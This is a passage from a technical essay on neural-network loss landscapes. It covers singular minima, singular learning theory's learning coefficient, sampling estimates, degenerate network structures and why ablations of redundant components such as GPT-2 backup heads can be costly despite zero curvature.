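If the remainder is zero everywhere nearby, the loss is zero wherever u = 0, whatever the value of v, so the minima form a smooth set. Otherwise, moving away in v generally raises the loss even along the best available path, and the minimum is a true singularity. Statisticians use "singular" more broadly. Muta and Imaizumi call a model singular if it has several best parameter settings or a degenerate Hessian at one of them, which includes (ab − 1)².

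| Loss and point | Squared part | Remainder | Minima nearby |
|---|---|---|---|
| (x − y²)² at (0, 0) | u = x − y² | 0 | A parabola |
| (ab − 1)² at (1, 1) | u = ab − 1 | 0 | A hyperbola |
| x² + y⁴ at (0, 0) | u = x | v⁴, with v = y | One point |
| x⁴ + 10(y − x²)² at (0, 0) | u = √10(y − x²) | v⁴, with v = x | One point |

The last row, the ravine example from Davis and colleagues, has both causes. A straight step along x raises the loss by 11t⁴, of which 10t⁴ comes from leaving the curve y = x² and t⁴ from the rest of the loss.

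Finding the new coordinates is impractical in a large network, but bent paths allow a partial check. If a single bend cancels the whole second-order output change on every input, the quartic term in the loss disappears, though higher terms may remain. For example, the loss (x − y²)² has one output, x − y², so when y moves from 0 to t, shifting x by t² cancels the change. The loss x² + y⁴ has two outputs, x and y², and shifting x doesn't affect y², so no bend removes the quartic term.

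Shirodkar needs an equivalent condition to derive how the Fisher matrix behaves near a singularity. The leading change in the log-probabilities along the flat direction must not be a linear combination of the changes that the curved directions produce. If it is, a suitable bend in the path can cancel it.

### Sets of minima that cross

The remainder can also vanish on several crossing lines, as u²v² does on the two axes. A two-weight network with target 0 has a loss of this form, (ab)². *Learning threshold neurons via the "edge of stability"* (2022) studies a family of such losses, which depend only on the product of two weights and are smallest where that product is zero.

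At (1, 0), the loss a²b² has curvature 2 along b and is constant along a, so the nearby minima form a smooth line and the remainder is zero. At the origin, which is the earlier case of the network w₁w₂x, two lines of minima cross along the axes, and the loss grows quartically along (1, 1). Curving the path cannot reduce this leading term, because any path that starts along (1, 1) leaves both axes at once, and its distance from the nearest minimum grows in proportion to the step. A network can reach such a crossing when a surplus hidden unit's incoming and outgoing weights are all zero. Rebjock and Boumal's theorem implies that growth is slower than quadratic at any such crossing if the loss has continuous second derivatives.

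The losses (ab − 1)² and (ab)² come from the same network and differ only in the target. The minima form a smooth curve for every target except 0, where they form two crossing lines. *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks* (2018) proves more generally that, for smooth activations, the weights that fit every target form a smooth surface, after an arbitrarily small change to the data if necessary. *The Geometry of Grokking* proves that, for any inputs, almost every choice of targets gives a zero-loss set on which the output gradients are linearly independent. This independence makes the remainder zero.

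These theorems suggest that curved minima are the normal case, but they are of limited use for ablations. Linear independence requires at least as many weights as numbers to fit, and a language model trained on far more text than it has weights does not meet that requirement. The behavioural loss also uses the network's own outputs as targets rather than a typical choice, so if training has taken the network to a singular point, those targets are by construction among the rare exceptions. Rebjock and Boumal give a weaker condition that does not require many weights. If the number of independent output gradients is the same throughout a neighbourhood, the set of minima there is smooth and the Morse–Bott property holds. In the two-weight network that number is 1 everywhere except at the origin, where it drops to 0.

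### Identifying the cause from measurements

A curved set of minima and a true singularity can both make the loss grow as the fourth power of distance, so the exponent measured along a straight line does not identify the cause. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) fits the behavioural loss along a line to cεᵝ, where ε is the distance moved. It treats any direction with β above 2 as degenerate and counts it as contributing 1/β to the model's effective dimension, compared with ½ for an ordinary direction. For (ab − 1)² at (1, 1), the direction (1, −1) has β = 4 and would count as ¼, but the correct contribution is zero because the weights can move along the curve ab = 1 without changing the loss.

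The paper justifies its choice of exponent partly by arguing that reparametrisation does not change it. That is true for a fixed path, but new coordinates can turn a straight line into a curve. In the logarithms p = ln a and q = ln b, the same loss is (eᵖ⁺ᑫ − 1)², and it stays at zero along a straight step of any length in the direction (1, −1). The starting point and direction are the same as before, but the order of vanishing changes from 4 to infinity.

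*Measuring Dead Directions* (Shirodkar, 2026) describes a case of this ambiguity in a real network. The paper's method moves the weights a distance t along a flat direction and measures how quickly the Fisher matrix's value along that direction rises. If the loss grows quartically, the value rises as t². In DINOv2, an image model, rotating an attention head's queries and keys together leaves the scores unchanged. Along the tangent to this rotation, the value rose as t², as it would for a true singularity of order 4. Shirodkar classified the direction as a symmetry because the value was about a million times smaller than for an ordinary direction.

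A gap that large is useful evidence, but its size alone cannot settle the question in general. At (0, t), J gives the same squared output change along y, 4t², for both (x − y²)² and x² + y⁴. The smallest eigenvalue of JᵀJ differs between them. It stays at zero for (x − y²)², because some direction always runs along a curve of constant output, and rises as 4t² for x² + y⁴. That eigenvalue is hard to read directly in a large network because, as Shirodkar notes, exact symmetries elsewhere in the weights also produce eigenvalues near zero.

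Another test is the distance back to the nearest minimum. After a small step t from a smooth set of minima, a correction of size about t² brings the behavioural loss back to zero. At an isolated minimum such as that of x² + y⁴, the correction has to be the full distance t. For t = 0.1 in the example at the start, the two distances are 0.01 and 0.1.

### Straight steps in image classifiers

The cause makes little difference to an ablation, because the weights follow a straight line either way and the loss rises. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024) provide evidence of how much damage straight steps along flat directions can do in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*. They studied the Laplace approximation, which represents uncertainty about a network's weights by a bell curve centred on the trained values. The curve is widest in the flat directions, where the data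 don't constrain the weights, so random draws land far from the trained values along those directions.

With weights drawn this way, a network with 44,000 weights classified only 14.6% of test images correctly on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. On images of clothing it scored 9.8%, no better than guessing among ten classes. Replacing the network's outputs with their first-order expansion, in which a flat direction has no effect on the training inputs, raised these scores to 92.6% and 86.2%. Roy and colleagues also tried keeping the original network and reaching new weights through many small steps, recomputing the curvature each time and moving only in directions where it was not zero. This raised the scores to 98.7% and 90.6%.

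The first-order expansion also removes higher-order effects in curved directions, so its better scores alone would not show that the flat directions caused the damage. The small-step method is stronger evidence because it uses the full network and avoids only the flat directions. The damage also lessened when Roy and colleagues added training data, which leaves fewer directions flat. They attribute the damage to curved reparametrisations. Their proof that these form smooth surfaces assumes output gradients of full rank, which excludes true singularities. The accuracy figures cannot confirm that assumption, because straight steps away from a true singularity would also lower accuracy.

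## What singular learning theory measures that the Hessian does not

The functions (x − y²)² and x² + y⁴ have the same Hessian at the origin and grow at the same rate along the y-axis. They differ in how much of the surrounding area has low loss. In the square where x and y run from −1 to 1, the region with loss below 0.0001 has an area of about 0.04 for (x − y²)² and about 0.0035 for x² + y⁴. Dividing the threshold by 10,000 shrinks the first area by a factor of 100 and the second by a factor of 1,000. Sumio Watanabe's singular learning theory characterises a solution by this rate of shrinkage.

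### Regular and singular models

In statistics, a model is a family of probability distributions, one for each setting of the weights. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) calls a model regular if no two settings give the same distribution and the Fisher matrix has no zero eigenvalue at any setting. Every other model is singular. Neural networks meet neither condition. Rescaling a hidden ReLU unit changes the weights but not the outputs. *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good* (Murfet, Wei and colleagues, 2020) shows that the Fisher matrix of a feedforward ReLU network has a zero eigenvalue at every non-trivial setting of the weights.

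Near a minimum of a regular model with d weights, the loss is approximately c₁w₁² + … + c_d w_d² in suitable coordinates, and every coefficient is positive. The weights with loss below ε fill an ellipsoid, whose volume is proportional to ε^(d/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ c_d). If one coefficient is zero, this formula gives an infinite volume, and the true volume depends on the higher-order terms of the loss. The Laplace approximation relies on the same formula, which is why Murfet and colleagues reject it for neural networks.

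The theory measures loss as the Kullback–Leibler divergence from a true distribution, and its standard results assume that some setting of the weights reproduces that distribution exactly. This assumption is doubtful for real training data, but the behavioural loss satisfies it automatically because the original network's outputs serve as the true distribution. The theory also requires the loss to be analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point. Networks with smooth activations such as tanh or GELU satisfy this, but the kink in ReLU can make the loss non-analytic.

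### How fast the low-loss volume shrinks

Take a small ball around a minimum, and let V(ε) be the volume of the weights in the ball whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. Watanabe showed that as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1)

Here c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient, and the whole number m is its multiplicity. From here on, λ never stands for an eigenvalue. If m = 1, the logarithm drops out and V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ. A smaller λ means the volume shrinks more slowly as ε decreases, so more of the neighbourhood has low loss when ε is small. Lau and colleagues express this as information: if m = 1, halving an already small tolerance ε adds about λ bits to the information needed to specify the weights.

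Watanabe developed the theory for statistics. Suppose a statistician draws weights at random and keeps those that fit n data points about as well as the best weights. The loss of the kept weights can exceed the minimum by about 1/n, so the fraction kept is roughly V(1/n), or n^(−λ) if m = 1. The negative logarithm of this fraction is λ log n, which is the complexity penalty in Watanabe's formula for comparing models. A regular model has λ = d/2, so its penalty is (d/2) log n, as in the Bayesian information criterion, a standard tool for choosing between models.

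### Six worked values

For the loss w², the weights with loss below ε satisfy |w| < ε^(1/2), an interval of length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. For w⁴ the interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4. In general, w²ᵏ has λ = 1/(2k), and a free direction contributes 0 because the loss does not limit the weight along it.

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (Ferry, Monod and Yano, 2026) gives two rules for combining losses that depend on separate variables. The first is that when the losses are summed, their coefficients add. If f(x) + g(y) is below ε, both terms are below ε, and if both terms are below ε/2, the sum is below ε. The volume for the sum therefore lies between two products of the separate volumes, and multiplying powers of ε adds their exponents. For x² + y⁴, this gives λ = 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4.

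For (x − y²)², the loss stays below ε when x is within ε^(1/2) of y². The low-loss region is therefore a strip of constant width around the parabola, so λ = 1/2, the same as for x² with y unused. y contributes nothing to λ, even though a straight step along it from the origin raises the loss as the fourth power. Lau and colleagues prove more generally that a smooth, invertible change of coordinates leaves λ unchanged. Such a change scales small volumes by bounded factors, which can alter c but not the exponent.

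The second rule covers products. A product takes the smaller of the two coefficients, together with its multiplicity, and if the coefficients are equal, their multiplicities add. For u²v², both factors have λ = 1/2, so the product has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. A direct calculation confirms this. The loss is below ε where |uv| < ε^(1/2), a cross-shaped region whose arms run along the two axes. In the square from −1 to 1, its area is

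4ε^(1/2) + 2ε^(1/2) log(1/ε)

The second term, which contains the logarithm due to m = 2, dominates for small ε. At ε = 0.0001 the area is 0.22, compared with 0.04 for the loss u² alone.

For w₁⁴w₂², the rule gives λ = 1/4 and m = 1. The area in the same square is 8ε^(1/4) − 4ε^(1/2), and the first term dominates for small ε. The minima again form two crossing lines. The loss grows as the fourth power of the distance from the line w₁ = 0, so the low-loss strip around that line is much wider than the strip around w₂ = 0, and it alone determines λ.

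| Loss | Rank of the Hessian at the origin | λ | m | 2λ minus rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| w⁴ | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| x² + y⁴ | 1 | 3/4 | 1 | 1/2 |
| (x − y²)² | 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| u²v² | 0 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 |
| w₁⁴w₂² | 0 | 1/4 | 1 | 1/2 |

The rank of the Hessian is the number of independent directions with non-zero curvature.

### Resolution of singularities

Most losses do not split into sums or products this neatly. For these, Watanabe's theory uses resolution of singularities, a theorem Heisuke Hironaka published in 1964. It guarantees new variables u₁, …, u_d in which the loss near a minimum is a product of even powers, with exponent 2k_j on u_j. The map from the new variables to the old ones may collapse a whole line to a point, so it rescales volumes by a factor that varies from place to place. That factor is also a product of powers of the u_j, with exponents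 h_j, times a function that is never zero.

With both in this form, each variable u_j gives the number (h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The learning coefficient is the smallest of these numbers, and m is the number of variables that share it. Covering a whole neighbourhood usually takes several sets of new variables, in which case the learning coefficient is the smallest number across all the sets.

For example, substituting x = ys into the loss x² + y⁴ gives y²(s² + y²), which is not yet a product of powers because s² + y² is a sum. Substituting s = yv then gives y⁴(1 + v²), where 1 + v² is never zero. Together the two steps set x = y²v, which rescales areas by y². The exponent of y is therefore 4 in the loss and 2 in the area factor, which gives (2 + 1)/4 = 3/4. Points close to the x-axis correspond to very large v and need separate substitutions. These give 3/4 and 1, so the smallest value is still 3/4.

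Hironaka's theorem guarantees that suitable variables exist, but Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026), in *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, describe computing them explicitly as generally impractical. They present the first algorithm that finds the exact learning coefficient λ for every polynomial loss in two weights. The algorithm plots each term xᵃyᵇ at the point (a, b), draws the lower-left boundary of these points, and finds where the diagonal crosses it. If the crossing is at (p, p) and the polynomial passes a further test, λ = 1/p.

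For x² + y⁴, the boundary runs from (2, 0) to (0, 4) and the diagonal crosses it at p = 4/3, so λ = 3/4. Expanding (x − y²)² gives x² − 2xy² + y⁴. The extra term lies on the same boundary, so the plot alone would again give λ = 3/4. The further test detects this error because the terms on the boundary form a perfect square. The algorithm then replaces x − y² with a new variable, whose square is the whole loss, and finds p = 2 and λ = 1/2.

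Real networks have far more than two weights. Mathematicians have derived exact learning coefficients for special families, including deep linear networks. *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks* (2026) says that general formulas for three-layer networks with analytic activations are largely unknown, and derives an upper bound instead.

### The Hessian's rank as a lower bound

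In November 2026 Muta and Imaizumi proved that, at any local minimum of an analytic loss,

rank H ≤ 2λ

Their proof starts from the splitting lemma's form of the loss, ‖u‖² + Res(v). The remainder Res is never negative, so the loss is at least ‖u‖², and the set of weights with loss below ε is no larger than it would be if the loss were ‖u‖² alone. With r curved directions, ‖u‖² has learning coefficient r/2, so the full loss has a learning coefficient λ of at least r/2.

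By the rule for sums, 2λ equals the rank of H plus twice the coefficient of the remainder. That coefficient is zero only if the remainder vanishes throughout a neighbourhood, so 2λ equals the rank exactly when the Morse–Bott property holds. When 2λ is larger than the rank, the solution is a true singularity. Comparing 2λ with the rank therefore separates the two causes of quartic growth. For (ab − 1)² at (1, 1), the rank and 2λ are both 1. For x² + y⁴, the rank is also 1 but 2λ is 1.5.

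Muta and Imaizumi give an example in which two solutions have the same λ but different Hessian ranks. A linear network with 3 inputs, 2 hidden units and 10 outputs has 26 weights, and its target function needs only one hidden unit. In the first solution, the surplus unit has non-zero outgoing weights but all its incoming weights are zero. In the second, all its weights are zero. Both solutions compute the target exactly and have λ = 7. The Hessian has rank 14 in the first, where half the rank equals λ, and rank 12 in the second, where half the rank is 1 less than λ.

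The missing 2 comes from the surplus unit. In suitable coordinates, the remainder at the second solution is ‖a‖²‖b‖², where a has 9 components for the outgoing weights and b has 2 for the incoming ones. The coefficients of the two factors are 9/2 and 1. The product's coefficient is the smaller of these, 1, which adds 2 to 2λ. Most of the low-loss volume around this solution lies where the incoming weights are near zero. Keeping them there imposes the same two constraints that appear as curvature in the Hessian at the first solution. Shrinking the surplus unit's outgoing weights to zero therefore removes two curved directions without making the solution more degenerate as measured by λ.

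A gap shows that higher-order structure exists but not what kind. The losses u²v² and y⁴ + z⁴ both have a Hessian of rank zero and λ = 1/2, but the first is zero on two crossing lines and the second only at a point. The multiplicity distinguishes these two losses, since it is 2 for the first and 1 for the second. It does not distinguish w⁴ from w₁⁴w₂², which also have the same rank and coefficient.

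In nonlinear networks, both sides of the inequality are hard to determine. Muta and Imaizumi tested GELU networks with up to five hidden layers, at weights chosen to make the output zero. The Hessian's eigenvalues shrank gradually, with no clear cutoff for treating the rest as zero. Their sampled estimate of 2λ was roughly an upper bound on the number of large eigenvalues. The results for ReLU networks, which the theorem does not cover, did not clearly follow the inequality.

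### The toy model of superposition

A low learning coefficient does not imply high-order terms. The toy model of superposition, a small network used to study how a layer can represent more features than it has dimensions, is an example. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) focuses mainly on a version that compresses six inputs into two hidden numbers and is trained to reconstruct the inputs from them. Only one input is non-zero at a time. The output is ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W is a 2 × 6 matrix and b holds six biases, so there are 18 weights.

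Each column of W represents one input as an arrow in the plane. In the 6-gon solution, six arrows of equal length point to the corners of a regular hexagon. In the 5-gon solution, five arrows form a pentagon, and the sixth has length zero and a negative bias.

| Solution | Loss | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 5-gon | 0.06874 | 7 |
| 6-gon | 0.04819 | 8.5 |

Both coefficients follow from counting dimensions. Rotating all the arrows together leaves the loss unchanged, which removes one of the 18 dimensions. At the 6-gon, the other 17 all affect the loss, so the coefficient is half of 17, or 8.5. At the 5-gon, the sixth arrow's two coordinates and its bias can also change slightly without affecting the loss, which leaves 14 dimensions and a coefficient of 7.

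Chen and colleagues call a solution minimally singular if, in suitable coordinates, the loss near it is a sum of squares that omits some variables. The remainder is then zero, and 2λ equals the rank of the Hessian. The two solutions' values of λ differ by 1.5 because the 5-gon has three more free variables, not because the loss changes from quadratic to quartic growth. Their square solutions are harder to analyze because the loss is not analytic there.

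As with other symmetries, the behavioural loss still grows quartically when the weights move in a straight line instead of following the rotation. Moving each arrow at right angles to itself by t times its length multiplies WᵀW by exactly 1 + t², so the loss grows as t⁴.

### Estimating λ by sampling near the trained weights

For large networks, researchers estimate λ from random samples. Lau and colleagues' method draws weights w near the trained weights w* with probability proportional to

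exp(−N[L(w) − L(w*)] − (γ/2)‖w − w*‖²)

The first term favours weights with low loss, and N sets how strongly. By default N is n/log n for n data points. The second term, with strength γ, keeps the samples close to w*. The estimate is N times the average excess loss:

λ̂ = N × average of [L(w) − L(w*)]

One-weight losses show why this works. When γ is small enough to ignore, sampling with the loss w² gives a bell curve with variance 1/(2N). The average excess loss is therefore 1/(2N), and multiplying by N gives 1/2. For w⁴, the average excess loss is 1/(4N), which gives 1/4. More generally, if V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the average excess loss is λ/N.

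The samples come from a modified training run called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of data, pulls the weights back towards w*, and adds random noise. Lau and colleagues tested the estimates on deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, where the exact coefficients are known, and the estimates closely matched them. This is good evidence that the method can work at scale, though only for networks without nonlinear activations.

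The theory behind the estimator is incomplete. Lau and colleagues conjecture that using γ to confine the samples leaves the coefficient unchanged under suitable conditions. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues note that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) documents how the estimator fails in practice. If the gradient term is too large, the estimate diverges. If the steps are too small, the estimate does not settle before the run ends. If γ is too small, the weights drift to a better solution elsewhere, and the samples no longer come from the neighbourhood of w*.

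The estimate can also depend on the choice of N. Hoogland and colleagues replaced n by the batch size in the formula for N, which lets the samples reach higher losses. Ferry and colleagues point out that with finite data the average loss need not change in proportion to 1/N, especially in deep models, and they correct for this by fitting a curve to results from several values of N. An estimate therefore describes the range of losses the samples covered, while λ is defined in the limit of zero excess loss.

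For these reasons, comparing estimates between similar networks is safer than relying on their absolute values. Lau and colleagues trained an image classifier, ResNet18, and found lower estimates with higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum. Test accuracy rose as the estimate fell. They had no exact values to calibrate the estimates against.

Hoogland and colleagues compared the estimate with the Hessian while training a small transformer on linear regression problems. They divided training into stages at points where the estimate levelled off. Only one of the four boundaries between stages was visible in the largest Hessian eigenvalues and the sum of all the eigenvalues. For part of the training, the estimate rose while curvature fell. This shows that the two measures can move independently, but it is weak evidence for high-order terms, because both Hessian statistics depend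 mainly on the most curved directions and could also fail to reflect a change in the number of free directions.

### Why λ does not give the cost of an ablation

The learning coefficient is one number for the whole neighbourhood of a solution, while the cost of an ablation depends on one displacement. Two losses that Hoogland and colleagues use as examples, each with three weights, show the difference:

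w₁² + w₂²  and  w₁² + w₂⁴ + w₃⁴

Both losses have λ = 1, but the first does not depend on w₃, while moving w₃ by 2 raises the second by 16. The two quartic directions in the second loss together contribute as much to λ as the quadratic direction w₂ does in the first, so the sum does not show which directions raise the loss most.

The coefficient also doesn't depend on how steep the loss is. Hoogland and colleagues note that aw₁² + bw₂² + cw₃² has λ = 3/2 for all positive a, b and c. Multiplying all three by a million makes every ablation raise the loss a million times as much but leaves λ the same. Likewise, 100w⁴ and w⁴ both have λ = 1/4. Steepness changes the constant factor in the formula for V(ε) but not the exponent λ.

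λ stays the same under smooth changes of coordinates, which makes it useful for telling a curved set of minima from a true singularity. But an ablation is a straight step in the actual weights, so no quantity that is the same in all coordinates can determine how much it raises the loss. For example, a smooth change of coordinates turns (x − y²)² into x², so both losses have λ = 1/2, yet a step of length 1 along y from the origin raises the first by 1 and leaves the second unchanged.

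The coefficient λ describes an arbitrarily small neighbourhood of a solution, so it also doesn't measure how far away the ReLU switches on. In the 5-gon solution, λ is 7 whether the sixth bias is −0.1 or −10. With the sixth arrow at zero, raising that bias by 1.1 leaves the sixth output at zero if the bias started at −10, but makes it 1 on every input if the bias started at −0.1.

Sampling covers a finite neighbourhood of the weights, but the estimate is an average over that neighbourhood. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) describes it as the typical change in loss under perturbations that are likely in the sampling distribution. That distribution favours displacements that raise the loss little, whereas an ablation moves the weights by a vector determined by the component being removed. The paper also introduces refined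 versions of the coefficient, which can be restricted to one part of the network, such as an attention head. These allow comparisons between heads, but each is still an average over many small changes to the head's weights. Removing the head is a single, much larger change, and heads with equal coefficients can differ in how much their removal changes the loss.

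## Network structures that make the quadratic term vanish

The learning coefficient measures how much degeneracy surrounds a solution, but not which part of the network causes it. The simplest place to look for a cause is a single layer. It multiplies the activations a(x) that it receives by a weight matrix W, and the rest of the network turns the result, p = Wa, into outputs. Let G(x) be the table of derivatives of the outputs with respect to p, which backpropagation computes. Changing W by ΔW changes the outputs, to first order, by

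G(x) ΔW a(x)

The quadratic term is therefore zero exactly when this product vanishes on every input in the dataset. Gaps in either the activations or the gradients can cause this.

### Activations that span too few dimensions

Suppose a layer receives three activations, and the third is the sum of the other two on every input. The activation vectors then span two dimensions instead of three, and r = (1, 1, −1) is orthogonal to all of them. Adding any multiple of r to a row of W leaves p unchanged, because a₁ + a₂ − a₃ is always zero. The outputs don't change either, so the direction is free. The two-weight network with inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2) was the smallest case.

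Bushnaq and colleagues show that each missing dimension gives as many free directions as the next layer has neurons. Any combination of these directions is also free.

Weights that act only on r can change without affecting the loss on the dataset, but a new input might produce activations that point partly along r. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that weight decay limits this risk. These weights increase the norm of W without improving the fit, so weight decay pushes them towards zero, which leaves little for an ablation to remove.

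The earlier layers must also stay fixed. In the network w₁w₂x above, with both weights at zero, changing w₂ alone leaves the loss unchanged only because the hidden activation is always zero, and changing w₁ as well makes that activation nonzero. This matters for methods whose components span several layers, because ablating such a component changes both what one layer writes and what the next one reads.

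### Output gradients that span too few dimensions

Now suppose that a direction u in the space of p satisfies G(x)u = 0 on every input. Adding t·uvᵀ to W, for any vector v, moves p by t(v·a)u. This has no first-order effect on the outputs, but p itself does change. To second order, the outputs change by

½t²(v·a)² × (second derivative of the outputs along u)

If this is non-zero on at least one input, the behavioural loss grows as t⁴.

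For example, suppose a weight w feeds two neurons with opposite signs, so that the output is GELU(wx) + GELU(−wx), where GELU is a smoothed version of the ReLU. At w = 0 the two slopes, ½ and −½, cancel, so for small w the output is about 0.8w²x². On inputs of size 1, the behavioural loss is about 0.00006 at w = 0.1 but 0.47 at w = 1.

If all of a neuron's outgoing weights are zero, the network's outputs don't depend on that neuron. Its incoming weights then receive no gradient and can take any value without changing the outputs.

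Bushnaq and colleagues therefore count each gap in the activations as real freedom to change the weights, but they warn that a gap in the gradients guarantees only zero eigenvalues in the Hessian. The gaps differ because p is linear in W, so if ΔW·a is zero, it stays zero however much ΔW is scaled up, whereas G is a slope at the current value of p and can change as soon as p does.

Suppose a layer has 4 inputs and 3 outputs, and therefore 12 weights. If the activations span only 3 of the 4 input dimensions, 3 weight directions are flat. If the gradients span only 2 of the 3 output dimensions, 4 are flat. When both hold, one direction is in both sets, so there are 6 distinct flat directions. Moving the weights along the 3 from the activations does not change the loss at all. Whether the other 3 also leave the loss unchanged or change it at fourth order cannot be determined from the Hessian.

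The product G(x) ΔW a(x) can also vanish when neither side has a gap. Suppose a ReLU neuron is off on every input where a certain feature is active. The gradient at the neuron is zero whenever the feature is active, and the feature's activation is zero on all other inputs, so the weight connecting them has exactly zero curvature. K-FAC gives this weight positive curvature because it averages activations and gradients separately. The loss stays at zero until the weight is large enough to switch the neuron on.

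Bushnaq and colleagues describe another degeneracy, which involves two layers at once. If two ReLU neurons, i and j, are active on exactly the same inputs, adding t times j's incoming weights to i's and subtracting t times i's outgoing weights from j's leaves the network's outputs unchanged. This works for any positive t, because the two neurons' preactivations always have the same sign, so adding a multiple of j's to i's never switches i on or off. A negative t works only until it is large enough to switch i on or off on some input. The value and output matrices of two attention heads with identical attention patterns can be changed in the same way.

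### Linear layers and hidden units at zero

Higher orders than 4 arise when several weights multiply one another and all of them are zero. The simplest case is a chain of L linear layers with one weight each, whose output is w_L ⋯ w₂w₁x. With every weight at zero, the chain fits the target function 0 exactly. Moving every weight to t gives the output tᴸx, so the loss is t²ᴸ⟨x²⟩ and its order is 2L. Shirodkar likewise finds that depth sets the order of this singularity. With ⟨x²⟩ = 1, the loss is:

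| Number of layers | Order | Loss at t = 0.5 | Loss at t = 1 | Loss at t = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.25 | 1 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.0625 | 1 | 5.1 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 1 | 57.7 |

The deeper chain's loss is much flatter near zero and much steeper beyond 1. Only layers that start at zero add to the order. If two of the five weights are zero and the other three are not, moving the two zero weights together gives a loss of order 4. A step that leaves any of the zero weights at zero does not change the loss. Because the loss is a product of squares, the learning coefficient λ is ½ for every depth L, and only the multiplicity grows with depth, being equal to L.

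This case mostly doesn't arise in transformers because each block adds its output to its input. A chain built that way computes (1 + w_L) ⋯ (1 + w₁)x. When all the weights are zero, it outputs x, and changing any one weight has a first-order effect on the output. High orders in a transformer therefore have to come from weights that multiply each other inside a single block.

A hidden unit is one such place. Shirodkar uses the term node-death for a unit whose incoming and outgoing weights have all collapsed to zero. If both sets of weights grow in proportion to t, the unit contributes tφ(tz) to the output, where φ is the activation function and z is what the unit would receive at t = 1. For small positive t this gives:

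| Activation function | Contribution to the output | Order of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | t² ReLU(z) | 4 |
| GELU | about t²z/2 | 4 |
| Squared ReLU | t³ ReLU(z)² | 6 |

Growing only the incoming or only the outgoing weights leaves the output at zero, so neither direction changes the loss. The same counting applies to the gated units in many current language models, which multiply two functions of the input before applying the outgoing weights. If all three sets of weights start at zero, the contribution grows as t³ and the loss has order 6.

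### Which of these structures make an ablation costly

Removing a dead unit doesn't change the loss, because its weights are already zero and so the displacement δ = −c is zero. The high order of the loss term describes how the loss changes when the weights grow away from zero, for instance in further training. The same is true of the chain of zero layers. Removing weights that read only missing activation dimensions also leaves the loss on the dataset unchanged.

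For an ablation to be costly despite zero curvature, the removed weights must be non-zero, and the outputs must respond to a large change in them but not to a small one. Redundant components can meet both conditions. Let a and b be the fractions of two components that are present, and let the output be

f = a + b − ab = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The output is 1 if either component is fully present and 0 if both are missing. With target 1, the squared error is

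L = (1 − a)²(1 − b)²

The intact network is at a = b = 1, where the derivative of f with respect to a, 1 − b, is zero. When either component is fully present, the output is insensitive to the other. The whole Hessian of the loss is zero, so the quadratic prediction is 0 for every ablation.

| Ablation | (a, b) | Quadratic prediction | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First component | (0, 1) | 0 | 0 |
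| Second component | (1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Half of each | (0.5, 0.5) | 0 | 0.0625 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 0 | 1 |

Removing a fraction t of both components raises the loss by t⁴. In the variables u = 1 − a and v = 1 − b, the loss is u²v², whose minima form two crossing lines. The set of minima is therefore singular where the lines cross, unlike the minima of (ab − 1)², which form smooth curves.

With n components, the output 1 − (1 − a₁) ⋯ (1 − a_n) gives the loss

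L = (1 − a₁)² ⋯ (1 − a_n)²

Removing a fraction t of each of the n copies raises the loss by t²ⁿ. Removing any n − 1 copies entirely leaves the loss unchanged, so with five copies a researcher could test every single copy, pair, triple and group of four without seeing any effect. Derivatives don't help either, because every derivative of the loss below order 2n is zero at the intact network.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula for two components in a proof comparing a backup that acts only when a primary component is missing with a component that does nothing. In the intact network, both can have the same activation, zero derivative and zero ablation effect, so no score computed from these quantities can distinguish them. They can be distinguished by removing the primary component first.

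This degeneracy comes from the term −ab, which stops the second copy from adding anything while the first is present. Two copies that add independently do not produce it. If f = (a + b)/2, the loss is (1 − (a + b)/2)², so removing one copy raises the loss by ¼ and removing both raises it by 1. The quadratic prediction is exact in both cases.

In the additive case, removing both copies raises the squared error by twice the sum of the increases from removing each one alone, even though the output is linear. A joint effect larger than the sum of the single effects is therefore evidence of an interaction only if the researcher measures the output itself, or something linear in it, instead of a squared error.

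Ordinary training does little to develop the second component fully, because the loss no longer depends on b once a = 1, and weight decay pushes b towards 0. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, makes the second component useful. If it removes each component independently with probability 0.1, the average loss is 0.1 with one full component but only 0.01 with two.

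### Backup heads in GPT-2

Attention heads are the best-studied case of possible redundancy in language models. *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019) reports that removing one head at a time from a translation model usually changed its score very little. This would happen if the heads were redundant, but also if most of them did nothing.

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) offers evidence of redundancy on one narrow task. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small should continue with "Mary". Attention heads called name movers copy that name to the output. Removing all of them at once lowered the logit difference (the correct name's score minus the other name's) by only 5%, because other heads then did the copying. The paper labels eight of these backup name movers, and suggests, but does not test, that dropout during training is the cause.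 *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a similar pattern between whole layers, in which a later attention layer appears to take over when an earlier one is ablated.

Gong and colleagues removed three name movers and the eight backups, separately and together. The logit difference was 2.57 in the intact model.

| Heads removed | Sum of the drops from single removals | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
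| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
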